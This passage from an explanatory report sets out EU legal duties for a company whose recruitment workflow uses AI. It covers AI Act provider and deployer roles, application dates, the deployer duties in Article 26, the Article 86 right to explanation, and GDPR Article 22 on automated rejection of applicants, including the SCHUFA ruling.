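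The best arrangement is probably to require safe defaults from the vendor, enforce limits on everyone, and reserve approval for the highest tier. Reviewers would then have fewer cases and more time for each. Nobody seems to have tested this combination against the alternatives in real companies.

### Legal duties in the EU

For high-risk systems, the AI Act places much heavier duties on providers, who develop an AI system, than on deployers, who use one at work. The recruiter's employer is a deployer. It may also be a provider, because the definition of a provider includes an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use. The definition doesn't specify whether arranging nodes on someone else's platform counts as developing a system.

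The Act classes AI for recruitment as high-risk, and the European Union postponed most of the rules for such systems in the July amendment.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and a duty to promote staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, including for AI that deals directly with people |
| 2 December 2027 | Most high-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment |
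| 2 August 2028 | Most high-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) explains that the transparency rules cover AI that interacts directly with people. They would probably cover the support agent that writes to customers, but it's less clear that they cover a model that scores CVs in the background. The training duty is now weaker than in the original Act. Companies must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

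From December 2027, the recruiter's employer will have the duties in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must:

- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the authorities if it may present a risk as defined in Article 79 of the Act
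- keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, such as data-protection law, provides otherwise
- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them

A workflow already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make theirs comply. Builders change their workflows often, so a private company's exemption may not last.

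Rejected applicants may also get a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the wording given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* lists a start date of 2 August 2026, and the amendment didn't change it. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that applicants can use the right before then.

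The postponement doesn't affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. The GDPR already requires companies to use personal data only for specified purposes, collect no more of it than they need and keep it secure. If someone steals the applicants' CVs, the company generally has 72 hours after learning of the theft to notify the authorities.

Article 22 of the GDPR is the most immediate problem for the recruiter. It generally forbids fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. One exception is when the person explicitly consents, but they can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. The original workflow rejected 280 people without anyone reading their CVs, so it would probably break this rule today unless an exception applied.

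Adding an approval button might not be enough to stop a decision from counting as automated. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that neither law sufficiently addresses the quality of human oversight. A recruiter who approves 280 rejections with one click would struggle to show that she made the decisions herself.
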